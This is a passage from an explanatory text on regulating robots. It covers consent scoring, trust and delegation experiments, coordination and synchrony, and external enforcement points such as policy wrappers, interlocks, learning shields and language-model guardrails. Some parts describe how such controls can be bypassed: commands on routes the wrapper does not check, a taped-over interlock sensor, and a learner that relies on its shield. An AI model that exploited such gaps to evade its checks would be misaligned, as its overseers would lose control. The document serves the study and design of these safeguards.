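- how ambiguous the consent was (0.3, weight 0.2)

The result is 0.495, which is above the example's threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask the patient again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot can go ahead. The robot must always ask before doing something that nobody can undo, such as throwing away someone's belongings, whatever the score.

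In a weighted sum, a good value for one factor can offset a bad value for another. If the bedside robot had arrived at once instead of after three hours, the score would have been 0.42 and the robot would have passed this test, even though the patient had never mentioned medicine. A separate part of the design detects that giving medicine is not a permitted action, which should be enough to stop the robot without any score. The example also omits the setting that allows consent to be passed on. If nobody had enabled that setting, the nurse robot could not have involved the pharmacy robot.

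Haklidir has not built the system, and he presents the formulas as an aid to thinking about risk. He notes that repeated requests may lead patients to agree automatically, and that the design cannot detect whether someone agreed under pressure. The design also does not yet handle a patient who changes her mind while the robots are on their way, a problem hospitals would have to solve before using such a system.

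### Why people delegate

A chain of delegation begins with a person who decides to rely on a machine. In *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025) studied that decision in an online experiment with 373 Italian speakers. Each participant had to build a tower of four coloured blocks by telling NAO, a small humanoid robot, which piece to move. Every instruction started a video in which the robot pressed a button and the piece moved on the screen.

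The researchers varied three features of the robot, which gave eight versions. The robot either completed the tower or failed. It moved either only the piece the participant had named or also the next one, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call overhelp. It was either friendly and lively or sullen, staying seated and complaining that moving the pieces was boring. Afterwards, participants rated how capable and likeable they found the robot and said whether they would delegate a new task to it.

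The robot's competence increased trust in its abilities, emotional trust and willingness to delegate. A pleasant personality increased only emotional trust, which had no significant effect on delegation. The robot's initiative changed how strongly competence affected trust in its abilities, and people who trusted those abilities more were also more willing to give it another task. So a hospital that wanted its staff to use a robot would do better to focus on its reliability than on its personality.

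The participants watched videos, had nothing to lose, and only stated their willingness to delegate rather than handing over real work. An experiment with a physical robot gave a different result. In *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker*, Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017) had people assemble and take apart an object with a robot that either worked properly or made faults. The faults did not significantly change how trustworthy, or even how competent, people thought the robot was. The experiments differ in too many ways to show why, but people working alongside a robot might work around its faults, whereas a robot that doesn't finish a tower has clearly failed.

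If competence does lead people to delegate, they risk handing over too much. A robot that has delivered a thousand packages on time has not shown that it can choose medicines or that it will respect a patient's refusal. Haklidir raises a similar concern based on the experiment, that people may delegate because a robot seems capable, without considering what they have consented to. Cantucci and colleagues did not test this, since none of their robots asked for permissions that the task did not require.

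Researchers could use the overhelping robot in such a test. A participant whose robot correctly moves the next block without being asked may be glad of the saved effort and give it a larger task. Researchers could then let participants choose which permissions to grant, including some the new task does not need, and see whether they grant more unnecessary permissions to a competent robot than to an incompetent one. Hospitals could collect related evidence from ordinary work by recording how often each robot attempts something it does not have permission to do and how many deliveries it completes successfully.

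## Signals, customs and synchronised movement

A nurse and a delivery robot that meet in a narrow corridor may both have permission to be there. Neither has the authority to order the other back, but one of them has to give way. Two people would settle this in about a second with a glance or half a step to the side. These signals are not orders, but they make one move more likely and another less likely, so they count as regulation in the broad sense that Feltovich and colleagues use.

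### Four ways to give way

Means that parties share for fitting their actions together are called coordination devices. Feltovich and colleagues describe four main types, and any of them could get the nurse and the robot past each other:

- Agreement: they settle the matter by communicating. The nurse says "after you", and the robot drives on.
- Convention: they follow a rule or custom that existed before they met, such as keeping to the right.
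- Precedent: they repeat what they did earlier in the same activity. The robot pulled into the linen-room doorway last time, so the nurse expects it to do so again.
- Salience: the situation makes one move obvious. A parked bed blocks the nurse's side, and there is an empty alcove beside the robot.

Agreement, convention and precedent each require something different from the robot. To reach an agreement, it has to recognise the nurse's words or gesture. A convention works only if the designers knew about it, and people in another country may keep to the left. Precedent requires a memory of earlier encounters. If the software deletes that memory whenever the robot recharges, the robot may then keep to the right while the nurse waits for it to use the doorway.

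Salience needs the least communication, and Feltovich and colleagues expect long-standing, practised teams to rely on it most. It is difficult to build into a robot because what is obvious to the nurse depends on what she can see. A scanner at ankle height may detect an empty alcove but miss the open cabinet door above it.

The devices may also conflict, as when the alcove is on the left and the custom is to keep right. A cautious designer might have the robot stop whenever it is unclear who should move. This works with a nurse, who will walk around it, but two robots with the same software could both stop and wait for each other indefinitely. They need a convention that treats them differently, such as letting the robot with the lower serial number go first.

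### How a signal gets through

All four devices depend on common ground, a term that Feltovich and colleagues take from the linguist Herbert Clark. It means the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share about what they are doing, including which rules they think apply. A nurse can say "the usual place" to a porter because both know where it is, but a robot that arrived that morning would not know.

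Partners lose common ground as they work, and a good reply to a signal helps to restore it. Clark's joint action ladder divides the reply into four steps. Suppose the nurse puts a package in the robot's drawer and says "take this to bay 3", but the hospital has one bay 3 on ward 4 and another in the day clinic.

| Step | What the robot does | Mistake the nurse could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | It chimes to show that a message arrived. | The robot did not pick up her voice. |
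| Perception | It displays the words "take this to bay 3". | The software heard "bay 8". |
| Understanding | It displays "bay 3, ward 4". | She meant the day clinic. |
| Action | It displays "leaving now by the goods lift". | The goods lift is out of order. |

The nurse notices the wrong ward at the third step and corrects it before the robot moves. This is the main benefit of the last two steps, which show how the robot has interpreted the message and what it intends to do while both are still easy to change. A robot that only chimed would have confirmed receiving the message and then taken the package to the wrong patient.

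Going through all four steps every time would be tedious. People shorten the exchange because evidence of a higher step is also evidence of the lower ones. If the robot announces "going to bay 3 on ward 4 by the goods lift", the nurse can infer that it heard and read her message. The short form works less well when something goes wrong, because a silent robot might have failed at any step.

Signals also mark where a joint activity begins and ends. In a shop, a customer who puts an item on the counter is ready to pay, while one who walks up still holding it may only want to ask a question. Feltovich and colleagues argue that software agents need a shared set of these entry and exit signals. People in a joint activity also accept a duty to tell the others before they leave. Most machines cannot be committed to a team the way a person can, but designers can still require them to report that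 they are leaving.

### From custom to rule

The KAoS group wrote a policy that required robots to beep before moving, much as cooks in a busy kitchen call out "behind you" when they pass someone holding a hot pan. Because the policy was outside the robots' own programs, it could cover several makes of robot at once. The researchers pointed out that a rule to "warn" would be more general than a rule to beep, since each robot could use whatever signal it had. The rule could also be limited to times when someone was within five feet.

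That last condition matters because people soon ignore a robot that beeps in empty rooms. The rule also needs to set how long before moving the robot should beep. If a person needs two seconds to look up and step aside, a beep half a second before the wheels turn will startle her without helping her. The cooks adjust all this without thinking, but a robot's designer has to choose a distance, a delay and a volume.

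Reporting when a job is finished is another custom that the group turned into a rule. Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues (2008), in *Progress Appraisal as a Challenging Element of Coordination*, explain why "finished" has to cover failure as well as success. A robot sent to fetch a wrench therefore has to tell whoever sent it if it finds the garage locked, even without a specific rule for that situation. Other policies require a robot to tell everyone in a joint task when the task ends, and to tell its teammates if they have abandoned the team's goal.

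Once people know that a robot must report when it arrives or gets stuck, they can also learn from its silence. If it has reported neither, it is probably still on its way, and nobody needs to ask.

Silence can also mean that the radio has failed, and how likely this is depends on the time. Suppose the link fails on 2 per cent of trips, and 99 per cent of robots with a working link report within seven minutes. Early in the trip, silence is normal and the chance of a failed link is still about 2 per cent. After seven minutes without a report, it is

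0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.67

The same silence now means a failed link in about two out of three cases. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any robot whose journey time is predictable. It is much weaker for open-ended jobs such as searching a building, where a long silence may be normal.

Feltovich and colleagues suggest a "heartbeat" for this problem, an automatic probe sent to each machine at regular intervals without interrupting its work. If the machine responds, the link is working and the machine is merely slow. They also want machines to have an agreed safe behaviour for when communication becomes impossible, so that people can still predict what they will do.

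An operator who steers a robot remotely gives so many small commands that constant acknowledgements would get in the way, which was another reason for the waiver. The researchers also recognised that a report at the end may come too late, and were working on robots that could report that they were struggling or delayed. A rule for these reports is harder to write than one based on something a robot can measure, such as its distance from a door, because whether a search is "going badly" depends on what the searchers hoped to find by now.

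### What happened on the pier

The search on the pier used both these reporting rules and the chain of command. It was part of a larger exercise that also used an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned boat, which is why the 2008 paper reports seven robots instead of five.

The pier had a fence on one side and water on the other, so the intruder had two ways out. The robots' acknowledgements were useful when the Commander formed the two teams, because a robot that has joined a team looks the same as one that has not received the order. He then marked an area on his display and told each team to secure one side of it.

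The Commander also asked to be told when each team was in position. The software turned this spoken request into a new obligation, and the robot leading one team reported when it arrived. No programmer could have written that rule in advance, because it concerned two teams formed only minutes earlier and positions the Commander had just chosen. The request was a coordination device based on agreement, and the software treated it like any other policy.

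The teams then searched the pier. The Lieutenant directed his robots by voice, with commands such as "turn left 45 degrees" and "move forward slowly". He could also add to the common ground as he worked. For example, he could outline an object on his display, name it as a shed, and send a robot to its right-hand side. Once the searchers had found the intruder and the Lieutenant had command of tBot, he drove it through the obstacles with a joystick and captured the intruder.

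The exercise showed that the parts could work together outdoors on real machines, which is an achievement given how often radio links and speech recognition fail. It had no comparison team, so it could not show that the rules made the search faster or safer, and two people with joysticks and a telephone might have caught the intruder just as quickly.

The researchers could fairly easily have compared searches with and without the reporting rules, using the same people and putting the intruder in a new place each time. They could have counted how often the Commander had to ask where a robot was, and timed how long a stuck robot went unnoticed and how long the search took. Even ten runs of each kind would have been more informative than one successful run.

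### Falling into step

Two people who walk and talk together often end up in step without agreeing to. Each sees or hears the other's rhythm and shifts slightly towards it. The same process could help a person and a robot that repeat a movement side by side. If both are packing boxes from a shared tray, for example, it could help them avoid reaching for the tray at the same moment.

A simple model treats each of them as an oscillator, something that goes through the same cycle again and again. The phase θ is how far each has got through the cycle, measured as an angle. The natural frequency ω is the pace each would keep alone. The coupling strength K is the most by which one can speed up or slow down in response to the other. If both adapt, their speeds are

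dθ₁/dt = ω₁ + K sin(θ₂ − θ₁)

dθ₂/dt = ω₂ + K sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

Whoever is behind speeds up and whoever is ahead slows down. Let φ be the difference θ₁ − θ₂. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dφ/dt = (ω₁ − ω₂) − 2K sin φ

The two are locked when φ stops changing, which requires sin φ = (ω₁ − ω₂)/2K. A sine always lies between −1 and 1, so they can lock only if their natural frequencies differ by at most 2K. If only one of them adapts, one coupling term disappears and the limit falls to K. At the exact limit, a small disturbance can break the lock.

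Suppose a worker alone packs 12 boxes a minute, a robot packs 9, and K is equivalent to 2 boxes a minute. If both adapt, the difference of 3 is below the limit of 4, so they settle at 10.5 boxes a minute each. The worker stays about 49 degrees ahead, or 0.8 seconds in a cycle of 5.7 seconds. If only the worker adapts, the limit is 2 and they cannot synchronise. The worker then gains a whole box on the robot every 27 seconds, and they repeatedly reach the tray at the same time.

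How much the worker and robot produce also depends on which of them adapts. Working independently, they pack a total of 21 boxes a minute, and this doesn't change when both adapt. With stronger coupling, the total would fall to 18 if only the worker adapted, slowing to the robot's 9, and rise to 24 if only the robot adapted, provided its motors could reach 12. A manager who checked only whether the two were synchronised would not learn which total they were producing.

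### Entry and exit points

Locking the two cycles is not always enough, because the steps within them may take different amounts of time. The worker and the robot could reach the tray together on every cycle, but if the robot takes longer to grip a box, its arm will still be there when the worker wants to move on. *Rhythm Patterns Interaction* (Mörtl, Lorenz and Hirche, 2014) therefore divides each cycle at recognisable events, such as arriving at a point and leaving it. Its robot adjusts its overall pace to match one pair of events and can also stretch or shorten individual steps to match others.

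They tested this with a human-sized robot that sat across a round table from a participant. Each picked up small objects and put them down where the other could collect them, and each also tapped a marked point. The robot tapped only when it was carrying something, so their cycles differed. In half the trials the robot kept a fixed pace, and in the other half it used the person's hand movements to predict when the current cycle would end and adapted its timing. The researchers did not tell participants about this or ask them to synchronise.

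The simple model has one stable relation, in which the two movements are roughly in step. Mörtl and colleagues built on an extended model with two stable relations, in step and half a cycle apart, because human pairs settle into both. For the table task, they gave the robot three stable relations, each with a different combination of picking, placing and tapping coinciding.

The matched events came closer together when the robot adapted, and the pair switched less often from one relation to another. These results come from nine of the twelve participants. The other three could not synchronise with the robot because they worked much faster or slower than it could manage. Leaving them out is reasonable in a test of whether the method works at all, but it makes the average result better than a factory should expect. The experiment measured timing, which the robot's controller was designed to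 improve, but did not establish whether the pair finished sooner or made fewer mistakes.

Eleven of the twelve participants noticed that the robot was reacting to them, and ten of those liked it. One person found it pleasant but slightly uncanny, and the one who disliked it described the interaction as unsteady. Mörtl and colleagues warn that a robot whose adaptation does not suit a person's own way of adapting may feel worse than one that does not react at all.

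### Who adapts to whom

In *Human unintentional and intentional interpersonal coordination in interaction with a humanoid robot*, Mostafaoui, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) distinguished people's adaptation to a robot from the robot's adaptation to them. Fifteen young adults moved one arm up and down in front of a NAO robot, which either kept a fixed rhythm or adapted to what its camera detected. The researchers told participants either to keep their own preferred pace or to synchronise with the robot. In another condition, participants wore blindfolds and headphones, so only the robot could adapt. The researchers scored synchrony from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

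| Instruction to the person | Robot | Synchrony |
|---|---|---|
| Keep your own pace | fixed rhythm | 0.31 |
| Keep your own pace, blindfolded | adapts | 0.80 |
| Keep your own pace | adapts | 0.83 |
| Synchronise | fixed rhythm | 0.93 |
| Synchronise | adapts | 0.94 |

The blindfolded condition suggests that the robot's adaptation, rather than mutual adaptation, produced most of the rise from 0.31 to 0.83. The robot reached 0.80 with a partner who could not see or hear it, and the difference from 0.83 was not statistically significant. For people who intended to synchronise, an adaptive robot added only 0.01. A designer whose users are willing and able to follow a steady rhythm may not need an adaptive robot.

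The low score for the fixed rhythm fits the model. Blindfolded participants took 3.17 seconds per swing, while the robot took 2.64 at its fixed rhythm, which made it about 20 per cent faster. Mostafaoui and colleagues note that unintended synchrony works best when the two are within about 10 per cent of their preferred frequencies. Beyond that, synchrony takes longer to appear or may not appear at all.

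When both could adapt without any instruction to synchronise, they averaged 2.82 seconds per swing. The simple model predicts 2.88, the period at the average of the two frequencies. This close match may be partly luck. The robot's controller was more complicated than the model, and the researchers also give the robot's starting frequency as 0.35 swings a second, or 2.86 seconds per swing. By that measure, 2.82 would not be a compromise.

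People may also adapt to a robot because it cannot adapt to them. *Resonance as a Design Strategy for AI and Social Robots* describes Nico, a drumming robot that followed a conductor's hand and the other players. When the tempo was too fast for its hardware, Nico played at half speed, and the musicians learned to accommodate its mistakes. Half speed still fits the music because every drumbeat falls on a beat of the tune. Similarly, the worker at the tray would find a robot moving at exactly half her pace easier to work around than one slightly slower than her.

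Carrying an object together couples two parties' movements much more strongly than seeing each other does. In *Leveraging Passive Compliance of Soft Robotics for Physical Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), people carried something with a soft-bodied robot, and over 60 per cent said the robot moved more slowly than they wanted. They rated their freedom to move as they wished at 2.53, compared with 3.78 and 4.41 in two earlier studies of human pairs, though the comparison is risky because the participants and conditions differed. The complaint about speed makes sense, because a person holding one end of a table has to move as slowly as the partner holding the other.

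### Anticipating the next task

People also synchronise whole tasks, as when a surgical nurse has the next instrument ready before the surgeon asks. *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System* (Shah, Wiken and colleagues, 2011) presents software that lets a robot do something similar. Chaski gets a shared plan that lists the tasks, their required order, who can do each one and how long each takes. It chooses the robot's next task just before the robot starts it, favouring choices that keep the person from waiting. The person and the robot are equal partners and don't give each other orders. Each announces when it starts and finishes a task, and the other takes this into account.

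In the experiment, a person built three structures from blocks, and the robot, Nexi, helped fetch bags of blocks from around the room. Nexi took 65 to 120 seconds to fetch a bag, and a person took 90 to 145 seconds to build the middle of the first structure. If Nexi left for the next bag when the person started on the middle, the person would wait at most 30 seconds, and often not at all. If Nexi left only when the person had finished and asked for the bag, the person would wait at least 65 seconds unless they had other work to do.

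Sixteen people took part, eight with Chaski and eight in a comparison group that told Nexi which bag to fetch each time. Both groups announced the start and end of each task, so they differed in whether the robot used those announcements to choose its own work. Idle time, which the researchers defined as time spent watching the robot without handling any blocks, averaged 44 seconds in the comparison group and 6 seconds with Chaski, a statistically significant reduction of about 85 per cent.

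The 38 seconds saved were under 5 per cent of the comparison group's average time for the whole job, which was nearly 14 minutes. Teams with Chaski finished 7 to 12 per cent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with eight people in each group only a large effect would have been. The experiment supports the claim that people wait less when a robot anticipates what they need, but whether they also get more done remains open.

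The comparison also leaves out a simpler robot that fetches the bags in a fixed, sensible order without listening to anyone. If Nexi had worked this way and reduced idle time by nearly as much, the benefit would have come from sparing people the effort of giving orders, not from adapting to them. The setting was easier than most workplaces. Participants read their announcements from a script, researchers could step in when speech recognition failed, and nobody could change their mind after committing to a task because Chaski could not yet make a new plan.

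People who worked with Chaski agreed more strongly that the robot was trustworthy, but this was the only one of 17 questionnaire statements on which the groups differed significantly. With so many statements, one such difference could easily be due to chance, so the evidence on trust is much weaker than the evidence on idle time.

### Synchrony and trust

Correia and Marques-Quinteiro (2025), in *Synchronous motion predicts enhanced perceived human–robot teamwork*, showed 34 people two online videos of a person and a robot moving their heads, in synchrony in one and out of synchrony in the other. Viewers rated the synchronous pair as more capable, smoother and more united, but they were not significantly more eager to join it.

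The order of the videos affected ratings of how smoothly the pair worked, which rose by 1.17 points when synchrony came second but fell by 2.42 when it came first and then disappeared. A robot that synchronises well and then loses the rhythm may therefore make a worse impression than one that never synchronises. Correia and Marques-Quinteiro suggest that people come to expect the synchrony and judge its loss harshly. However, the viewers only watched a pair nodding together, not working on a task, and the experiment measured neither trust nor performance.

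In *Brain-Robot Interface for Exercise Mimicry* (2025), Bartkowski and colleagues found that people who interacted directly with a robot gave it higher trust ratings when it synchronised its movements with theirs, although it did not look human. The ratings do not show whether the trust was deserved, and people might check a robot's other work less carefully if they trust it because it moves in time with them.

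Synchrony may also be a result of working well together. Scheer, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Work together, move together*, had 34 pairs of people do a jigsaw puzzle, either jointly or separately, and then jump on trampolines facing each other. Pairs who had cooperated on the puzzle jumped more in time with each other. If the same holds for people and robots, a factory could not conclude that synchrony improves teams just because its best teams were also its most synchronised.

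*Synchrony, Affect, and Perceived Autonomy in Virtual Robot-Facilitated Anxiety Support Groups* (2026) examined synchrony among the human members of simulated, robot-led support groups. Greater synchrony was not consistently associated with better outcomes, and it was associated with more negative attitudes towards robots. The members may have been responding to one another instead of the robot, so this does not contradict the other findings. But it is a good reason not to program a robot to maximise synchrony for its own sake.

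### Matching the traffic

On a motorway, moving in time with others can mean breaking the law. Suppose the posted limit is 65 miles an hour and most cars are doing 75. A self-driving car has to choose between them. Feltovich and colleagues use highway speed to distinguish three kinds of norm:

- What people do: the speed of the traffic around the car, perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit in dry weather and much lower on ice.
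- What people tolerate: how far a driver can depart from that speed before others honk, crowd the car or call the police.
- What is written: the posted limit, with the traffic code and the courts behind it.

The car can measure the traffic's speed with its sensors and look up the limit on its map. Tolerance is harder to detect, because it usually shows only after someone has gone beyond it by driving too slowly or too fast. At 65 the car may irritate the drivers behind it, and at 75 in heavy rain it may alarm them even if everyone else is driving at that speed.

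The argument for matching traffic is that other drivers can predict the car more easily and have less reason to overtake it. This is a serious argument because Feltovich and colleagues treat predictability as the main purpose of regulation. But a car travelling at 75 hits harder than one at 65 and needs more room to stop. A manufacturer that programs its cars to speed also makes that choice in advance for every car it sells, whereas a driver makes it for one car on one day.

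Regulators have already had to choose between the written rule and common practice at stop signs. In February 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States to disable a feature that let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Many human drivers do the same and others seldom object, but the recall held the cars to the written rule. It concerned only one manoeuvre, and doesn't show whether a car travelling at 65 miles an hour among cars at 75 has more or fewer collisions than if it matched their speed. Answering that would take crash records that compare self-driving cars at both speeds on the same roads and in the same weather.

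Until such records support speeding, the speed limit is the better maximum. The car can still match slower traffic, as it should on ice. When the traffic is faster, the car can stay in the slow lane, where other drivers expect slower vehicles and can pass more easily.

The number of such cars also matters. Each car that copies the traffic's speed affects the average that the next car will copy, so a large fleet of them would help keep everyone at 75. Other drivers will overtake a few cars that hold to 65, but if half the cars on the road did so, drivers who wanted to go faster would find fewer gaps, and actual speeds might move closer to the posted limit.

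## Enforcing limits from outside the machine

A hospital can keep its delivery robot out of the operating-theatre corridor by fitting doors that do not open for it. Alternatively, it can watch the corridor with a camera and take the robot out of service if it goes in. The doors make a violation impossible, while the camera only lets someone detect one and respond. Researchers who design artificial societies, in which many software agents trade or work together under shared rules, call the first approach regimentation and the second enforcement. Most people use "enforcement" for both, so "sanctioning" is a clearer name for the second.

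### Preventing a violation or punishing it

An online auction uses both regimentation and sanctioning. The software rejects any bid made after the auction has closed. It cannot detect that a seller has described a broken camera as working, so the site lets buyers complain and suspends sellers who lie. When somebody can recognise a violation only afterwards, the site has to rely on sanctions, because regimentation requires something that can recognise the violation before it happens.

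Regimentation suits rules that prevent irreversible harm, such as a robot arm crushing a hand. It works less well for rules that need many exceptions, because a locked door also stops a robot bringing blood for an emergency operation. Sanctioning allows for justified violations, since whoever reviews the footage can decide that the robot was right to go in.

A fine can influence a robot directly only if its designers program it to count penalties, as the nurse-roster program did. Otherwise, the sanction has to reach someone who can change the robot. Suppose a courier company saves €2 whenever its robot cuts through a park closed to robots, and wardens catch one trip in fifty. The company still profits on average from breaking the rule unless the fine is at least €100. The city could instead impound the robot and cancel its permit, which would stop the next violation even if the company were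 willing to pay the fines.

### One action through the checkpoint

Regimentation by software needs an enforcement point, a place outside the machine's own decision-making where something checks each action and can change or block it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control*, described one for KAoS in 2006. They put a wrapper, a layer of software, between whatever gives the robot commands and the robot's own control program. If the hospital robot used this wrapper and its planner decided to collect a sample from the theatre corridor, the action would go through these steps:

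1. The planner proposes the drive, and the wrapper intercepts the command before it reaches the wheels.
2. The wrapper translates the command into the vocabulary of the policies, as a movement by this robot to that corridor.
3. The Guard, a program on the robot that holds a copy of the policies, compares the movement with them and with the context, such as the time of day.
4. The wrapper passes the command on, adds something to it (a beep before moving, for example) or blocks it.
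5. If a policy requires a record, the robot logs the attempt and the result.

The Guard can still run the check from its local copy when the radio link fails, although the copy may then be out of date. A check takes about ten milliseconds, during which a robot moving at one metre per second travels one centimetre. That is fast enough for choosing a corridor but too slow for keeping a two-legged robot upright, which may require a thousand corrections a second. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend using policies for matters that people care about and leaving balance to the robot's own controller.

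In a simulated Mars mission for NASA, an astronaut asked a robot to take his picture. The robot needed to move closer, but a policy forbade it to move because of an earlier task. The wrapper blocked the movement, so the robot could not take the picture, even though no rule mentioned pictures. Because the wrapper checked movements as well as whole tasks, one ban covered every task that involved moving. Obligations then required the robot to report the failure and, if the astronaut agreed, to offer the task to a second robot. The second robot had to beep before it set off.

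An enforcement point can also change an action instead of stopping it. *Policy Management across Multiple Platforms and Application Domains* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2008) describes policies that lower the resolution of a robot's video before it reaches someone who isn't allowed to see the details. Other policies give a person steering the robot a higher frame rate than someone who is only watching.

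### Whether the machine has to cooperate

*Toward trustworthy adjustable autonomy in KAoS* describes policies as a way to regulate software components without "requiring the cooperation of the components being governed". This would be useful to a hospital that buys robots from several suppliers and cannot inspect their programs. A locked door can stop a robot without its cooperation, but a software check can do so only if several conditions are met.

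Every relevant action must go through the check. If the supplier's technicians can steer the robot over a separate connection, or if its obstacle-avoidance program sends commands straight to the wheels, the wrapper has no effect on those movements. KAoS also lets actions through unchecked if no current policy concerns them, and its vocabulary only needs to include actions that someone expects to regulate.

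The check also has to use correct information. Johnson and colleagues cite an accident in which an unmanned aircraft followed an accidental command to taxi at 155 knots. Its operators knew the taxiing speed limit, but the aircraft had no information about it. They suggest that a policy could have provided an extra layer of safety. The policy would have worked only if the software had correctly registered that the aircraft was on the ground, because 155 knots may be a normal speed in the air.

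Enforcing an obligation depends more on the robot than enforcing a prohibition does. A wrapper can keep a robot still by withholding a command, but it cannot make a robot without a speaker beep. Even for prohibitions, a robot that can read the rules is more useful than one that is only blocked when it tries to break them. In a demonstration for the US Navy, the researchers closed off an area while four robots were out on a mission, and the robots drove around it on their way back. A robot without access to the rules might have tried to cross the area repeatedly and been stopped each time.

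The robot's manufacturer must also cooperate, because each make of robot needs its own translation layer, and writing one requires access to the robot's commands. The wrapper can therefore block an action whatever the robot's planner does, but only once it is in place and controls every route to the motors. The hospital must still decide what happens if the wrapper crashes. Letting commands go straight to the wheels would remove every limit, while blocking them all would stop the robot, possibly in front of a fire exit.

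### Interlocks, emergency stops and distance

Factories used enforcement points such as interlocks long before robots had planning software. An interlock makes a machine's movement depend on another condition, usually the position of a gate. In a simple version, opening the gate to a robot's work area stops the robot. A stricter version keeps the gate locked until the arm is at rest, so that nobody can reach it while it is moving. Neither version needs information about the robot's task. But both depend on a sensor, and a worker who has to clear a jam forty times a shift may tape a spare magnet over it so that the gate always registers as closed.

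An emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger and can reach the button. It may cut the power immediately or brake the machine before cutting it, which is safer if an unpowered arm would fall. Releasing the button must not restart the machine; restarting requires a separate command. Because people react slowly and may be looking elsewhere, safety standards treat the emergency stop only as a supplement to other protection.

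Protective distance allows people to work near a robot without a fence. Sensors track how close they are, and the robot has to stop before anyone can reach it while it is still moving. The current standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218:2025, uses a formula from an earlier technical specification:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sp is the protective distance. Sh is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops, Sr is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and Ss is its stopping distance. C allows for how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them. Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

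Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards her at 1.0. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, covering 0.15 metres as it brakes. A single margin of 0.2 metres replaces the last three terms.

- The person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres.
- The robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it brakes.
- It covers 0.15 metres while braking.
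- The margin adds 0.20 metres.

The total is 1.09 metres. Well over half of this comes from the person's movement, so even a stationary robot would need most of the distance if it took as long to make itself safe. Each extra tenth of a second the sensor takes to react adds 0.26 metres, because the person and the robot both keep moving. If the robot halved its speed and braked equally hard, it would stop in half the time and a quarter of the distance, and the protective distance would fall to about 0.69 metres. A robot can therefore slow down as people approach instead of stopping whenever someone walks past.

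The calculation protects people only if they behave as the designer assumed. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds the robot needs to stop, and would reach it while it was still moving. A designer who expects people to run, for example in a hospital corridor, has to use a higher speed for them in the calculation and accept that the robot will stop more often.

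### Shields for machines that learn

A robot that learns by trial and error may try something dangerous before it has learned not to. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually favours the actions that earn more. A shield is an enforcement point that removes unsafe actions from the program's options or replaces them before they happen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites 2018 work by Alshiekh and colleagues for the idea.

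A shield should interfere as little as possible. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a definition in which a shield specifies a set of allowed actions for each situation. If the learner's choice is in that set, the shield leaves it alone. Otherwise, an allowed action replaces it, which in that paper's system is the one with the highest expected reward.

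Suppose a vacuum cleaner is learning to clean a landing at the top of some stairs. Its shield estimates the chance that each action will lead to a fall:

| Action | Estimated chance of a fall | Allowed at a limit of 0.01? | Allowed at a limit of 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.03 | no | no |
| Left | 0.004 | yes | no |
| Right | 0.0005 | yes | yes |
| Stop | 0 | yes | yes |

If the learner chooses "forward", the shield makes it turn or stop instead. The learner must then attribute the result to the action it actually took. If the vacuum cleaner turned left, stayed on the landing and recorded this as a success for "forward", it would learn to drive towards the stairs and rely on the shield to stop it. The mistake would stay hidden until someone switched the shield off.

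*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates shielding in a simulated grid where the learner has to cross slippery ground beside lava. The software calculates the risk of every action in every position and hides the unsafe ones at each step of training. The risk limit, set at either 0.01 or 0.001, determined how far the learner had to stay from the lava. In a second grid, an opponent chased the learner, and the software calculated risk as if the opponent would always make its most dangerous move.

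Even when the risk of each action is limited, the total risk grows with the number of actions. If the vacuum cleaner took 100 actions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a fall, it would have a 63 per cent chance of falling at least once. At 0.1 per cent per action, the chance would be just under 10 per cent.

Risk estimates are also harder to obtain for a real staircase than for a grid, because only the grid has a complete set of rules from which software can calculate them. A shield can instead estimate risks from experience, but then the robot has to try some actions before anyone knows whether they are safe. If the shield blocks every unfamiliar action, the robot cannot learn which ones are harmless. Trying the actions in simulation first reduces the danger, as long as the simulated stairs resemble the real ones.

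### Guardrails for robots that use language models

Robots that plan with large language models need a different kind of check, because their plans can include almost anything that someone can describe in words. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets people write rules with three parts. A trigger is the event that starts the check, a condition determines whether the rule applies, and an enforcement sets what happens next. One rule, triggered by "pour", stops the robot if the target is not on a list of things that may get wet. Other rules require the user's confirmation, make the language model reconsider, or substitute a prepared action. For example, when a self-driving car comes within ten metres of the vehicle in front, a rule changes its following and stopping distances.

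The researchers compared a simulated household robot with and without AgentSpec. They gave it risky tasks from ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop, and safe tasks, such as watering a houseplant. Without the rules, the robot carried out between 0 and 79 per cent of the risky tasks, depending on the category, but with them it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. Each check took about a millisecond.

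The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test collection. Twelve rules covered 250 risky cases, and the pouring rule alone handled 96. They say they developed the rules on a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, but both groups contained the same kinds of hazard. The result shows that short rules can stop dangers somebody has already described.

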